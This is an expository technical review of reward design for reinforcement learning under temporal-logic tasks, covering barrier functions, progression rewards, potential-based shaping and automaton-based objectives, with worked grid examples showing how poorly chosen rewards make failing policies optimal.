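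The method requires the designer to know $f$ and $g$, whereas Q-learning on the product MDP needed no model of the world. Every guard must consist of inequalities whose left-hand sides change smoothly with the state, which suits distances and angles better than a proposition such as "a customer is waiting". The robot must also be able to brake or turn hard enough to carry out the correction. Even then, the barrier protects only against the conditions in the trap guard and any others that the designer adds.

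Li and Belta use a similar device, a control Lyapunov function, to steer the robot towards its next goal. The program finds the exit with the highest robustness, ignoring the trap edge, and sets the goal at the centre of the corresponding region. The Lyapunov function is the squared distance to that point, and a further inequality requires it to shrink at a certain rate. The quadratic program can violate this inequality for a large penalty, but it can never violate the barrier inequality. The robot carries out the sum of three actions: the learned one, the barrier's correction and the push towards the goal.

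### The experiment

Li and Belta tested the system on a simulated robot with two controls, forward speed and steering speed. The robot had to reach goal 3, but only after visiting goal 1 or goal 2, and it had to stay inside a straight channel until it reached goal 3. Leaving the channel before then led to the trap state. Two obstacles moved near the channel in ways the controller could not predict. They were left out of the formula and handled by an additional reward that grew with the robot's distance from the nearer one.

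The state had 14 dimensions: three for the robot's position and heading, six for the positions of the goals, four for the positions of the obstacles, and one for the automaton state. The agent learned through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a neural-network policy in small updates, using batches of five episodes of up to 200 steps each. The goals changed position between episodes and sometimes lay outside the channel. An episode ended early only if the robot completed the task, so leaving the channel or hitting an obstacle reduced the agent's reward but did not end the episode.

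Li and Belta compared learning alone, learning with the barrier, learning with the Lyapunov function, and learning with both. All four reached similar returns by the end of training. The Lyapunov function sped up early learning but made the returns more erratic, because it pulled the robot towards the nearest goal regardless of obstacles or the channel. With the Lyapunov function and no barrier, performance dropped suddenly at one point in training, when the nearest goal lay outside the channel.

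With the barrier, the robot never left the channel during learning. Without it, violations became smaller as the penalty took effect, but they did not stop. The agents without the barrier also stayed further from the obstacles, because they could leave the channel to get around them.

Each trained agent then went through 20 test trials with the barrier on, and a trial now ended if the robot hit an obstacle. The agents that had trained with the barrier succeeded more often. Li and Belta explain that the others had sometimes relied on driving outside the channel to avoid obstacles and reach goals, so they tended to get stuck at its edge once the barrier was on. Under the formula, however, leaving the channel before reaching goal 3 makes success impossible. The agents learned these detours anyway, which suggests that the penalty did not outweigh what they gained by leaving, as in the example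 with $c_r = 1$.

The results support training with the same barrier that the robot will have later, but they are weaker evidence that the barrier helps an agent learn the task itself, because the agents trained without it were tested with a controller that was new to them. The samples are also small. An agent with a true success rate of 80% could easily succeed in anywhere from 13 to 19 of 20 trials. The spread in the published learning curves comes from the five episodes in each batch, so it does not show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

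A robot stuck at the edge of the channel has not violated the formula, and its automaton can still reach acceptance. In one example run without a learned policy, the Lyapunov function pushed the robot towards goal 2, outside the channel, and the barrier held it at the edge to keep it out of the trap state. In another run, an agent with the Lyapunov function, the barrier and a learned policy also set off towards goal 2. It had learned that pushing against the barrier brought a low return, so near the edge it turned towards goal 1 and finished the task.

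For this to work, the learned action must be strong enough to override the push towards the goal, and the barrier's correction must be strong enough to override both. Li and Belta therefore set separate limits on the three actions. They found that these limits, $c_r$, the weight of the obstacle reward and several other constants noticeably affected the outcome. With the formula, the designer doesn't have to write the reward by hand but must still tune these constants, a burden that Li and Belta name as a problem for future work.

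### Leaving violations to the barrier

Later in 2019, Li, Serlin and colleagues applied the method to two robot arms that make and serve hot dogs, in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*. One arm turns on the grill, cooks the sausage, puts it in a bun and adds ketchup. The other serves the hot dog when a customer is present. The automaton for cooking has 22 states, and the one for serving has 8. The reward again omits the trap edges, but it has no penalty term, so only the barrier deals with violations.

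The reward also depends on whether the robot can influence a condition. The serving arm can move its gripper to a plate but cannot make a customer appear. If an exit depends only on conditions that the robot cannot influence, the reward is minus the size of the robot's action, so the robot earns the most by keeping still. Without this rule, the robot's reward would rise or fall as customers came and went.

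For comparison, the researchers also trained agents without the barrier. In those runs, a violation ended the episode, and the final reward was the barrier function's value at that moment, a negative number that reflected the depth of the violation. A shallow violation therefore brought only a small penalty, and ending the episode also spared the agent any negative rewards in the remaining steps. The violations nevertheless became smaller during training, and none occurred in the runs with the barrier.

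In 30 test trials per policy, the barrier noticeably improved the success rates for both tasks. Li, Serlin and colleagues attribute this to the agent no longer having to learn what to avoid and to its episodes lasting longer because violations do not end them early. Their experiment cannot separate these two effects. In the mobile-robot experiment, episodes continued after violations, so longer episodes cannot explain the difference there.

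The guarantee in the hot-dog experiment applies to the gripper's planned path. The researchers modelled the gripper's motion with simple linear equations that leave out the arm's joints. They trained the policies in simulation and then ran them directly on the real arms, where performance depended on how closely the arms could follow the planned path.

### Exits that lead backwards

Removing the trap edge does not ensure that the remaining exits are useful. Zhang, Liu and Belta (2022), in *Distributed Control using Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping*, point out that the earlier reward is given for leaving the current automaton state, whether or not the move brings the automaton closer to acceptance. In their example, one of two robots on a 5 × 5 grid has to do a job on its own, and then both have to meet and do another job together. When they have reached the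 meeting place, only the shared job remains. But the robots also get a positive reward for walking away, because that takes the automaton out of its current state too.

Zhang and colleagues start from a simpler reward of 1 for reaching acceptance and −1 for entering the trap. To this they add a robustness term, which compares the outcome of each robot's action with what would have happened if it had stood still, and a term for progress through the automaton. The progress term is positive if a transition shortens the path to an accepting state and negative if it lengthens it. They trained the robots 500 times with each reward:

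| Reward | Runs that found the optimal policies |
|---|---|
| 1 for acceptance, −1 for the trap | 70.2% |
| the same, plus robustness | 68.4% |
| the same, plus robustness and progress | 83.0% |

The difference between the first two figures is small enough to be due to chance, so robustness alone did not make success more likely in this task, but adding the progress term did. Zhang and colleagues did not test that term without robustness, so it is unclear whether the robots needed both. Most of the failures they inspected were unrelated to the trap. The robots finished the individual job and then wandered nearby without ever doing the shared one.

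Later work has relaxed the requirement for a known model of the robot. In *Safe-Critical Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic through Gaussian Processes*, Cai and Vasile (2021) estimate uncertain dynamics statistically and also handle tasks that never end. In *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Liu, Nishioka and Belta learn the model together with the policy. Other methods learn the safety constraints.

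## When the best-paid policy enters the trap state

Li and Belta measure progress by distances in the robot's surroundings, so the designer has to write every condition as an inequality. Kwon and colleagues use only the automaton to measure progress, which works for any co-safe formula. On the flag grid, however, their simplest reward function gives more reward for completing half the task than for completing all of it, and a small penalty meant to correct this makes deliberate failure the robot's best policy.

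The comparison covers the three policies described earlier. Moves always succeed, the discount factor is 0.9, and each episode has a limit of 25 steps. The blue-only policy collects one flag after 10 steps, the both-flags policy collects its flags after 16 and 20 steps, and the yellow policy ends the episode in the trap state after 5 steps.

### Distance to acceptance

Each automaton state $q$ gets a number $d(q)$, its distance to acceptance. Kwon and colleagues take the definition from earlier work by Lacerda and others on planning for service robots. An accepting state has distance 0. For any other state from which acceptance is possible,

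$$d(q) = \min_{q'} \left[ d(q') + \log_2 \frac{2^{|AP|}}{|\delta_{q,q'}|} \right]$$

where $|AP|$ is the number of propositions and $|\delta_{q,q'}|$ is the number of labels that take the automaton from $q$ to $q'$. The logarithm treats a transition as harder if fewer labels trigger it. A trap state gets the number of propositions times the number of automaton states, which is always more than the distance of any state that can still reach acceptance.

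The flag task has three propositions, so it has eight labels. Four of them contain *b*, so the step from q_b to q4 has difficulty log₂(8/4) = 1, and $d(q_b) = 1$. By symmetry, $d(q_o) = 1$. The trap state q3 has distance 3 × 5 = 15.

The initial state has distance 2 because a cell with both an orange and a blue flag would complete the task in one step. Two of the eight labels contain both flags, so this step has difficulty log₂(8/2) = 2. The route through q_b has length 4, since only the label {o} leads from q0 to q_b and that step has difficulty 3. The grid has no cell with both flags, but the distance still includes the one-step route because it is computed from the formula, not from the labels the robot can meet.

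*Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (Kantaros, 2022) uses a similar distance but first deletes transitions that would require the robot to be in two places at once. It also leaves the reward unchanged and uses the distance only to choose which actions the robot tries while exploring.

### Half the task pays more

The progression reward for a move from $q$ to $q'$ is the reduction in distance, $\max\{0, d(q) - d(q')\}$. It is zero for transitions that the automaton can later reverse, because otherwise the robot could collect the same reward repeatedly.

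Each flag gives a reward of 1. The blue-only policy gets its reward on the tenth step, for a return of $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. The both-flags policy gets $0.9^{15} + 0.9^{19} \approx 0.34$, and the yellow policy gets 0. The blue-only policy has the highest return but never completes the task. This happens because discounting makes the two late rewards worth less together than the one early reward. With a discount factor above about 0.915, the both-flags policy would have the highest return.

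This reward does not penalize the agent for entering the trap. The distance rises from 2 to 15, but the maximum in the formula turns the negative difference into 0.

### Failing early to avoid penalties

The progression reward also gives the robot no reason to hurry apart from discounting. Kwon and colleagues therefore define a hybrid reward, with a weight η between 0 and 1. If the automaton stays in the same state, the robot receives $-\eta\, d(q)$. If the automaton changes state, the robot receives $1 - \eta$ times the progression reward. With η = 0.1, each step in q0 costs 0.2 and each step in q_b or q_o costs 0.1. The discounted totals are:

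| Policy | Penalties | Progress | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue only | −1.50 | 0.35 | −1.15 |
| Both flags | −1.64 | 0.31 | −1.33 |
| Yellow | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The yellow policy now has the highest return. Under it, the agent receives a penalty of 0.2 four times and enters the trap on the fifth step, where it receives no further penalty because the episode is over. Under the other two policies, the agent keeps receiving penalties while it looks for flags.

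The trap state's distance of 15 was meant to mark it as the worst state, with a penalty of 1.5 for each step the robot stays there. The robot never receives this penalty because the episode ends first. Kwon and colleagues do not calculate the return for a longer episode, but it follows from their definitions. Twenty more steps at −1.5 would add about −7.8 to the yellow policy's return, bringing it to about −8.5, far below the returns of the other policies.

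Even if the episode continued after entering the trap, the blue-only policy would have a higher return than the both-flags policy for any η, because the both-flags policy collects less discounted progress and incurs larger total penalties. When episodes end in the trap, η only determines which wrong policy has the highest return. This is the yellow policy if η is above about 0.045 and the blue-only policy if η is lower.

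If a program ends episodes on failure and penalises ordinary steps, it therefore has to penalise the failure too. In this example, a single penalty of 1 for entering the trap would narrowly put the yellow policy last, at −1.34. The penalty needed depends on the step penalties the robot would otherwise have accumulated. Rewarding every step causes the opposite problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that such rewards can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending.

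Taheri and Aksaray (2025), in *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, choose the trap penalty so that failing early is never better than wandering forever. Each step carries a penalty of β, and entering the trap carries a single penalty of β/(1 − γ), which equals the discounted sum of the step penalties over an endless run. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, a robot that enters the trap gets a return of −10 whether it does so on the fifth step or the five-hundredth, and so does one that never finishes. Every run that completes the task gets more than −10, and one that takes 20 steps gets −8.78.

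Taheri and Aksaray prove that under this reward the best policy never enters the trap. Their robot moves without errors and can read the labels of neighbouring cells before entering them, and they assume that some policy always has a chance of success. If a robot sometimes slips, the best policy might still risk entering the trap to finish sooner.

### Raising the reward for the missing step

Kwon and colleagues change the distances during training and leave the end of the episode as it is. After every N episodes, the program checks how often the agent has completed the task. If that rate is below a threshold, the program finds the automaton state closest to acceptance that the current policy can reach. It adds a constant θ to the distance of that state and of every state at least as far from acceptance. Closer states keep their old distances, so the next step forward becomes worth about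 θ more.

Suppose the agent has learned the blue-only policy and θ is 100. The closest state it reaches is q_o, at distance 1. The distance rises to 101 for q_b and q_o, 102 for q0 and 115 for the trap, and stays at 0 for q4. Collecting one flag still gives a reward of 1, but the flag that completes the task now gives 101. The both-flags policy gets $0.9^{15} + 101 \times 0.9^{19} \approx 13.85$, the blue-only policy still gets 0.39 and the yellow policy still gets 0.

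In the hybrid version, each update also divides η by θ, so that the larger distances do not produce larger penalties. The same update gives 12.97 for both flags, −0.52 for blue only and −0.35 for yellow. Walking into yellow at once is still better than collecting only the blue flag, so if the robot could not reach the orange flag, walking into yellow would be its best policy until another update changed the rewards.

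For this calculation, Kwon and colleagues assume that the agent had been following a policy that collects one flag. But the best of the three policies under the original hybrid reward is the yellow one, which gets no closer to acceptance than q0. If the agent learns that policy first, the update raises only the distances of q0 and the trap, and the large reward goes to the first flag. Applying the same rules repeatedly gives these returns:

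| Updates so far | Blue only | Both flags | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.15 | −1.33 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 38.5 | 20.1 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 39.1 | 34.4 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 39.1 | 47.9 | 0.00 |

The agent fails at first, completes half the task after one update, and completes the whole task after three. A larger θ does not shorten this sequence, because it also raises the reward for the first flag.

### What the theorem guarantees

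Kwon and colleagues prove that after finitely many updates, an optimal policy for the updated reward also achieves the best possible "task progression". They define a policy's task progression by the state closest to acceptance that the policy can reach. The proof compares the current optimal policy with one that gets closer to acceptance. An update leaves the current policy's return unchanged and raises the other policy's return by at least $p\,\gamma^{H-1}\theta$, where $H$ is the maximum length of an episode and $p$ is the probability of a run that makes the extra progress. If $\theta$ is large enough for this increase to exceed the gap between the two returns, the next optimal policy makes more progress. The automaton has finitely many states, so task progression can improve only finitely many times.

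"Can reach" is a weak condition because any probability above zero satisfies it. A policy that completes the task once in a thousand runs and otherwise enters the trap has the same task progression as a policy that always succeeds, which is the best possible. The expected return does depend on the probability of success, but it also discounts later rewards. Suppose a shortcut past the yellow flag completes the task in 10 steps half the time and otherwise ends in the trap. The reward of 101 for the last flag alone gives the shortcut an expected return of about 19.6, compared with 13.85 for the safe 20-step route. The optimal policy then enters the trap in half of its runs, which is consistent with the theorem.

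*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews methods that change rewards during training and makes a related distinction. The theorem concerns the method's own measure of progress and does not show that policies optimal for the original reward remain optimal. It also assumes that the agent has found an optimal policy before each update, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network trained for a fixed number of episodes.

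The update also cannot correct every mismatch between the automaton and the grid. After 16 steps, the both-flags policy is in q_b and 4 steps from finishing, while the blue-only policy is in q_o after 10 steps and cannot finish in time. The update raises the distance of both states from 1 to 101, so it still does not distinguish them. In *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) object more generally that a single automaton state leaves out much of how an agent is carrying out a task. They propose recording whether each part of the formula is true, false or still open.

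### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Intermediate rewards need not change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that a designer can assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every move. The agent receives a state's potential on arrival and gives it back on departure. Over an episode with N steps, everything in between cancels:

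$$\text{shaped return} = \text{original return} + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The starting potential is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which one is best. The final potential can change which policy is best, because shaping subtracts a state's potential only when the agent leaves that state, and the agent never leaves the last one. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example with two final states. One has reward 0 and potential 1000, and the other has reward 100 and potential 10. From a starting state with potential 0, the agent prefers the state with reward 0 whenever γ is above 10/99. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including at a time limit.

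Kwon and colleagues compared their rewards with other methods, including three algorithms for reward machines that use potential-based shaping. These three algorithms failed on tasks that the agent cannot complete. Kwon and colleagues argue that this is because the algorithms "cannot distinguish between good and bad terminal states". Toro Icarte and colleagues, who designed the shaping, acknowledge that it must give both kinds of terminal state the same potential.

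Their coffee task, in which breaking a decoration ends the episode, shows what this does. Delivery pays 1 and nothing else pays anything. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate potentials from the reward machine alone: −0.9 before the agent has coffee, −1 afterwards, and 0 in both terminal states. With γ = 0.9, the rewards become:

| Event | Original reward | Reward with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| A step without coffee | 0 | 0.09 |
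| Fetching coffee | 0 | 0 |
| A step with coffee | 0 | 0.1 |
| Breaking a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0.9 |
| Breaking a decoration with coffee | 0 | 1 |
| Delivering the coffee | 1 | 2 |

Breaking a decoration earns a large reward but ends the stream of small ones. An agent that breaks one on its first step gets 0.9. An agent that breaks one on its fifth step gets four rewards of 0.09 and then 0.9, which also total 0.9 after discounting. Pacing up and down forever gives the same total, and delivery always adds to it. The best policy is therefore the same as without shaping, and the agent can tell a good ending from a bad one by the original reward, even though the potentials are equal.

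The criticism is stronger during learning. If a Q-table starts at zero and α is 0.5, one collision raises its entry to 0.45, while one harmless step raises its entry to only 0.045. For a while, the agent will tend to repeat the collision. A time limit can make this tendency permanent if the program ignores Grześ's rule. With a limit of 25 steps and no correction at the end, an agent that paces until time runs out gets 0.84, and one that fetches coffee without delivering it gets 0.83. Both get less than the 0.9 for breaking a decoration. Kwon and colleagues do not describe how the comparison methods handled time limits.

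When a task is impossible, correct shaping leaves the agent with nothing to learn. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if terminal potentials are zero, all finite runs that miss the goal have the same return. For example, if a wall blocks the office, fetching coffee earns no more return than breaking a decoration. The original reward already had this property because it was given only for delivery, and shaping preserves it. If the agent should do as much of an impossible task as it can, it needs a different objective, which the progression reward provides.

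### The experiments

Kwon and colleagues tested their rewards in four simulated domains:

| Domain | Task |
|---|---|
| Office world, a 12 × 9 grid | Fetch coffee and mail in either order and deliver them, avoiding obstacles |
| Taxi world, a 5 × 5 grid | Pick up a passenger and drop them off at the right place |
| Water world, a box of floating balls | Touch red, then green, then blue, with no other colours before green |
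| HalfCheetah, a running robot with six joints | Reach the farthest of five locations |

Each domain had a deterministic version, a noisy version in which actions sometimes went wrong, and an infeasible version in which the agent could not complete the task, for example because the office was blocked or the blue balls were missing. The researchers ran every method ten times and regularly tested the current policy over five episodes, recording how often it completed the task and giving it a point for each sub-goal it reached.

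The main comparison methods were the three algorithms for reward machines. QRM trains a separate network for each machine state, CRM trains one network with the extra updates described earlier for other machine states, and HRM learns a separate skill for each transition. A fourth, naive method used no shaping and gave a reward of 1 for any transition that reduced the distance to acceptance.

The adaptive rewards generally led to better policies sooner, and the hybrid version did best overall. In most deterministic environments, the agents reached a success rate of 1. They did worse with noise, and in the noisy office world QRM and CRM overtook them. Kwon and colleagues suggest that their agent had settled on the nearer coffee machine, which made the rest of the route longer. If so, it made the same mistake as the blue-only policy, taking an early reward for a sub-goal at the expense of the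 whole task. Toro Icarte and colleagues had found that HRM makes this mistake too in their own office world.

The adaptive rewards had their largest advantage on infeasible tasks, where the comparison methods learned little. No agent could complete these tasks, so the researchers compared the agents only on points for sub-goals. The adaptive rewards gave credit for sub-goals, whereas the reward machines gave it only for completion. The result shows that an agent can learn to do part of an impossible task if it is rewarded for the parts, but it is not evidence that QRM or CRM is a poor learning algorithm.

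Shaping may also have hurt the performance of the reward-machine algorithms in water world and HalfCheetah. Toro Icarte and colleagues had found that shaping helped in grid worlds but not in continuous ones, and that it made every method worse when a single network had to learn all their water-world tasks. Kwon and colleagues still used it in all four domains.

The naive reward matched the adaptive ones in HalfCheetah, where the sub-goals are equally far apart, but it was usually the worst method elsewhere. The adaptive method needs more tuning. Frequent updates seemed to help with infeasible tasks, while longer intervals worked better for feasible ones because they give the agent time to learn before the reward changes. Designers often do not know in advance whether a task is feasible. For the hybrid reward, Kwon and colleagues recommend penalties of about 0.001 or 0.0001 per step, compared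 with 0.2 at the start of the flag example.

They also gave the reward machines a reward of 1 for each intermediate step, and all three algorithms performed worse. But they tested this only in the deterministic office and taxi worlds, where the agent could complete the task anyway. They did not try it on the infeasible tasks, where the reward machines had nothing to learn from without such rewards.

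## Tasks without end: two small grids and an added goal state

The tasks so far all had an end, but a robot that has to keep returning to its dock, or to settle in one place for good, never finishes, so a designer cannot reward it for finishing. The reward has to come from the condition under which the automaton accepts an infinite run. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), Sadigh, Kim and colleagues took their rewards directly from that condition and stated a theorem that an agent maximising these rewards satisfies the formula with probability 1 whenever some policy can. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses two four-cell worlds to show that this theorem is false, and then proposes a reward that works.

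### Rewards from a Rabin automaton

A deterministic Rabin automaton can express F G *a* ("eventually *a* holds forever"), which no deterministic Büchi automaton can, because its acceptance condition can also require that some transitions eventually stop. The condition is a list of pairs $(B_1, G_1), \dots, (B_k, G_k)$ of sets of transitions. (Sadigh and colleagues use sets of states, which makes no difference here.) The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions from $B_i$ only finitely often and transitions from $G_i$ infinitely often. For F G *a*, one state and one pair are enough. $G_1$ contains the transitions on labels with *a*, and $B_1$ contains the rest.

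To turn this into a reward, Sadigh and colleagues pick one pair $i$ and pay

- $+R_+$ for a transition in $G_i$,
- $-R_-$ for a transition in $B_i$,
- 0 for any other transition.

A discount factor close to 1 should make the agent return to $G_i$ forever, and a large penalty should make it stop visiting $B_i$. Since the designer does not know which pair is right, the agent learns a separate policy for each. A graph search then checks whether any of these policies satisfies the formula with probability 1. The theorem guarantees that at least one does if a policy that does so exists, the discount factor is close enough to 1, and the penalty is large enough.

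The method did well in two experiments. In the first, a robot on a 5 × 5 grid had to visit regions A and B infinitely often and never enter C. With rewards of ±500, a discount factor of 0.98 and 600 trials of 200 steps, it learned a satisfying policy. In the second, which had 11,840 product states, the method learned a controller for the traffic lights at two intersections, and the controller often satisfied its formula. Both formulas needed only one Rabin pair, so the experiments could not show what goes wrong with two pairs.

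### Leaving a cell that satisfies the formula

The first grid has two rows of two cells. The robot starts in a corner. The other cell in its row has the label {g0}, the other cell in its column has {g1}, and the cell diagonally opposite has {b}. The formula is

(F G g0 ∨ F G g1) ∧ G ¬b,

which requires the robot to settle in one of the two *g* cells and never to enter the *b* cell. There are two actions. *Rest* keeps the robot where it is. *Go* takes it to the other cell in its row with probability *p* and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − *p*.

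The robot can satisfy the formula with probability 1 by going once and then resting forever, since both cells it might reach are good. The Rabin automaton has two states, "safe" and a trap for runs that have entered *b*, and it has two pairs, one for each way of settling down. The rewards per step are:

| Where the robot is | Reward from the first pair | Reward from the second pair |
|---|---|---|
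| Start cell | $-R_-$ | $-R_-$ |
| g0 cell | $+R_+$ | $-R_-$ |
| g1 cell | $-R_-$ | $+R_+$ |
| Anywhere, with the automaton in the trap | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent learns from the first pair and ends up in the g1 cell by chance. Staying there would satisfy the formula, but the agent would receive the penalty $R_-$ at every step. If it leaves, it either enters *b*, where the automaton enters the trap state and the penalties stop, or returns to the start and gets another chance to reach g0. The agent leaves because both outcomes give it more reward than staying.

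Let *V* be the probability that this agent, from the start, ends up resting in g0. It gets there directly with probability *p*. Otherwise it is in g1, from where it returns to the start with probability 1 − *p*. Therefore

$$V = p + (1-p)^2\,V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)^2} = \frac{1}{2-p}.$$

The same calculation for the second pair gives 1/(1 + *p*). With *p* = 0.5, both values are 2/3, so whichever pair the designer chooses, the agent fails in a third of its runs, even though it could have completed the task every time.

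A larger penalty doesn't help. With *p* = 0.5 and $R_+ = R_- = 1$, resting in g1 gives a long-run average reward of −1 per step. Leaving gives 1/3, because a third of the runs that leave g1 end in g0 and the rest end in the trap, where they receive no reward. Raising $R_-$ to 100 lowers the first figure to −100 and doesn't change the second. Applying $R_-$ in the trap as well wouldn't help either. Resting in g1 counts as a failure under the first pair, so the agent would lose as much there as in the trap, and leaving would still give it a chance of reaching g0.

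The gap in the proof is a proposition that Sadigh and colleagues state without proving. It states that a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 only if its runs satisfy the same pair wherever they settle. The definition of acceptance requires only that each run satisfies some pair. In the grid with *p* = 0.5, half the runs of the correct policy satisfy the first pair and half satisfy the second.

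### More reward from a riskier policy

The second grid needs only one pair, and its set *B* is empty, so the condition is the same as that of a deterministic Büchi automaton. The formula is G ¬b ∧ G F g, "never enter *b*, and visit *g* again and again". The robot starts in cell 0, cell 1 has the label {b}, and cells 2 and 3 have the label {g}. From the start the robot has a choice:

- The safe action takes it to cell 3, from which it goes back to cell 0 and chooses again.
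- The risky action takes it to cell 2 with probability *p* and to cell 1 with probability 1 − *p*. Once in cell 2, it can stay there forever.

The agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, which is a step that ends in a *g* cell while the automaton is not in the trap. Always choosing the safe action satisfies the formula with probability 1 and earns a reward on every second step, for an average of 0.5. The risky policy earns a reward on every step if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so its average is *p*. With *p* = 0.9, the agent chooses the risky policy because its average is higher, and it breaks the rule against *b* in one run out of ten.

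Discounting gives the same result. The safe policy has a return of $1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma^2)$ and the risky one has $0.9/(1-\gamma)$, which is larger for any discount factor above 1/9. The theorem requires a discount factor near 1, where the returns are furthest apart.

A designer might add a penalty for the trap. In this grid, a penalty of more than 4 per step would be enough, since 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. But the penalty needed depends on *p*, which the designer doesn't know. With *p* = 0.99, it would have to exceed 49. If cell 1 were an unmarked pit, like the one in the corridor, the automaton would never enter a trap, so there would be nothing to penalise.

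This happens because the formula requires only that the robot visit *g* infinitely often, while the reward depends on how frequently it does so. Replacing the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic one does not fix this if every accepting transition still earns the same reward, so the researchers extend their criticism to the early method of Hasanbeig and colleagues. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) obtain a correct average reward for formulas that no finite beginning can violate, in environments where the agent can always return to where it was.

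### Where runs settle

The correct objective follows from a standard fact about end components in MDPs. An end component is a set of states, together with some of the actions available in each, such that the chosen actions never lead out of the set and let the agent get from any state in it to any other. In the product for the second grid, cells 0 and 3 form one end component with the safe action and the move back. Cell 2 forms another with the action of staying put, and the trap is a third.

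Under any policy, a run eventually stays in some end component with probability 1. The agent can then take each of the component's actions infinitely often. If one of these actions produces an accepting transition, the agent can satisfy a Büchi condition with probability 1 from anywhere in the component. The highest satisfaction probability in the product is therefore the highest probability of reaching an end component that contains an accepting transition.

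When the transition probabilities are known, a program can find these components by searching the product's graph and then compute the best way to reach them. A learning agent would have to explore the world thoroughly and build a model before it could define its own reward.

A memoryless policy fixes the action in each state, which turns the product into a random process without choices. Its runs settle in sets of states that they never leave. Such a set is an accepting component if it contains an accepting transition and a rejecting component if it does not. The trap is a rejecting component under every policy, but other rejecting components depend on the policy. If a robot that should keep returning to its dock paces in a corner instead, the corner is a rejecting component, even though the robot could leave by choosing other actions.

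### An automaton that guesses

To use this fact for every LTL formula, one needs a nondeterministic Büchi automaton for formulas such as F G *a*. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) has two parts. It starts in a part without accepting transitions, and at some point it jumps to a second part, where it is deterministic and can accept. For F G *a* it looks like this:

| State | On a label with *a* | On a label without *a* | Jump |
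|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (initial) | q0 | q0 | to q1 |
| q1 | q1, accepting | trap | none |
| trap | trap | trap | none |

The jump is a guess that *a* will hold from then on, and the agent decides when to make it, because jumps are actions in the product. Suppose *a* means that a pendulum is upright. If the agent jumps while the pendulum is still swinging, the next fall sends the automaton to the trap. Waiting a hundred steps longer than necessary doesn't affect acceptance, which depends only on what happens in the long run. But if the agent never jumps, the automaton remains in q0 and rejects the run, even if the pendulum stays upright forever.

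This trap state differs from the ones in the flag and key tasks because the agent can enter it without having failed the task itself. After a premature guess, the agent could still balance the pendulum for good and so satisfy F G *a*, but the automaton could no longer accept the run. Every run the product accepts satisfies the formula, but a run it rejects may satisfy the formula too, so the product can underestimate how often a policy succeeds but never overestimate it.

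For some automata, the underestimate affects even the best policy. One example is the formula G *a* ∨ G *b* in a world that starts in a cell where both *a* and *b* hold. The agent then moves with equal probability to a cell where only *a* holds or one where only *b* holds, and stays there forever. Every run satisfies the formula. An LDBA that postpones the choice between "always *a*" and "always *b*" while both hold can accept every run. Another LDBA for the same formula requires that choice at the first step, so in its product with this world no policy achieves an acceptance probability above 1/2.

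*Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) calls an automaton "good for MDPs" if, in every MDP, the best probability of acceptance in the product equals the best probability of satisfying the formula. Every deterministic automaton qualifies, since it makes no guesses. Known translations of LTL formulas also produce LDBAs that qualify. Not all nondeterministic Büchi automata qualify. The paper gives one that accepts every sequence made up of two labels, yet has acceptance probability 0 in the product with a certain random process.

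A deterministic Rabin automaton is easy to convert. We keep the original as the first part and add one copy of it for each pair. When the agent jumps to copy *i*, it guesses that the run will take no more transitions in $B_i$. In that copy, the transitions in $B_i$ lead to a trap and those in $G_i$ are accepting. If the original has *n* states and *k* pairs, the result has about (*k* + 1)*n* states.

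In the first grid, the Rabin reward required the designer to choose a pair before the robot moved. After the conversion, the robot moves first, then jumps to the copy for g0 or g1 depending on where it landed. It stays there and takes accepting transitions forever, so its probability of success is 1 for any *p*.

### The added goal state

The conversion does not fix the problem of the second grid, in which a policy gets more reward by accepting more often. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* solves it by ending the run at a random accepting transition. The construction adds to the product a goal state that the agent can never leave. The designer chooses a number ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1. Each accepting transition leads to the goal state with probability 1 − ζ, and the probabilities of its ordinary outcomes are multiplied by ζ. The agent receives a reward of 1 for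 reaching the goal state and no other reward. Rewards are not discounted, so a policy's expected return is its probability of reaching the goal state.

With ζ = 0.99, each accepting transition has a 1% chance of ending the run with a reward. A policy that keeps producing accepting transitions will eventually reach the goal state, and the agent gains nothing by producing them faster.

A program can also run the enlarged product on the fly. Whenever the automaton takes an accepting transition, the program, with probability 1 − ζ, gives the agent the reward and ends the episode. Ordinary Q-learning can then train the agent.

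For a fixed memoryless policy, let $P_{\text{acc}}$ be the probability that a run in the original product is accepting, and let $P_{\text{goal}}$ be the probability that a run in the enlarged product reaches the goal state. The researchers prove four statements:

1. From a rejecting component, $P_{\text{goal}} = 0$.
2. From an accepting component, $P_{\text{goal}} = 1$.
3. From any state, $P_{\text{goal}} \ge P_{\text{acc}}$.
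4. If $P_{\text{goal}} = 1$, then $P_{\text{acc}} = 1$.

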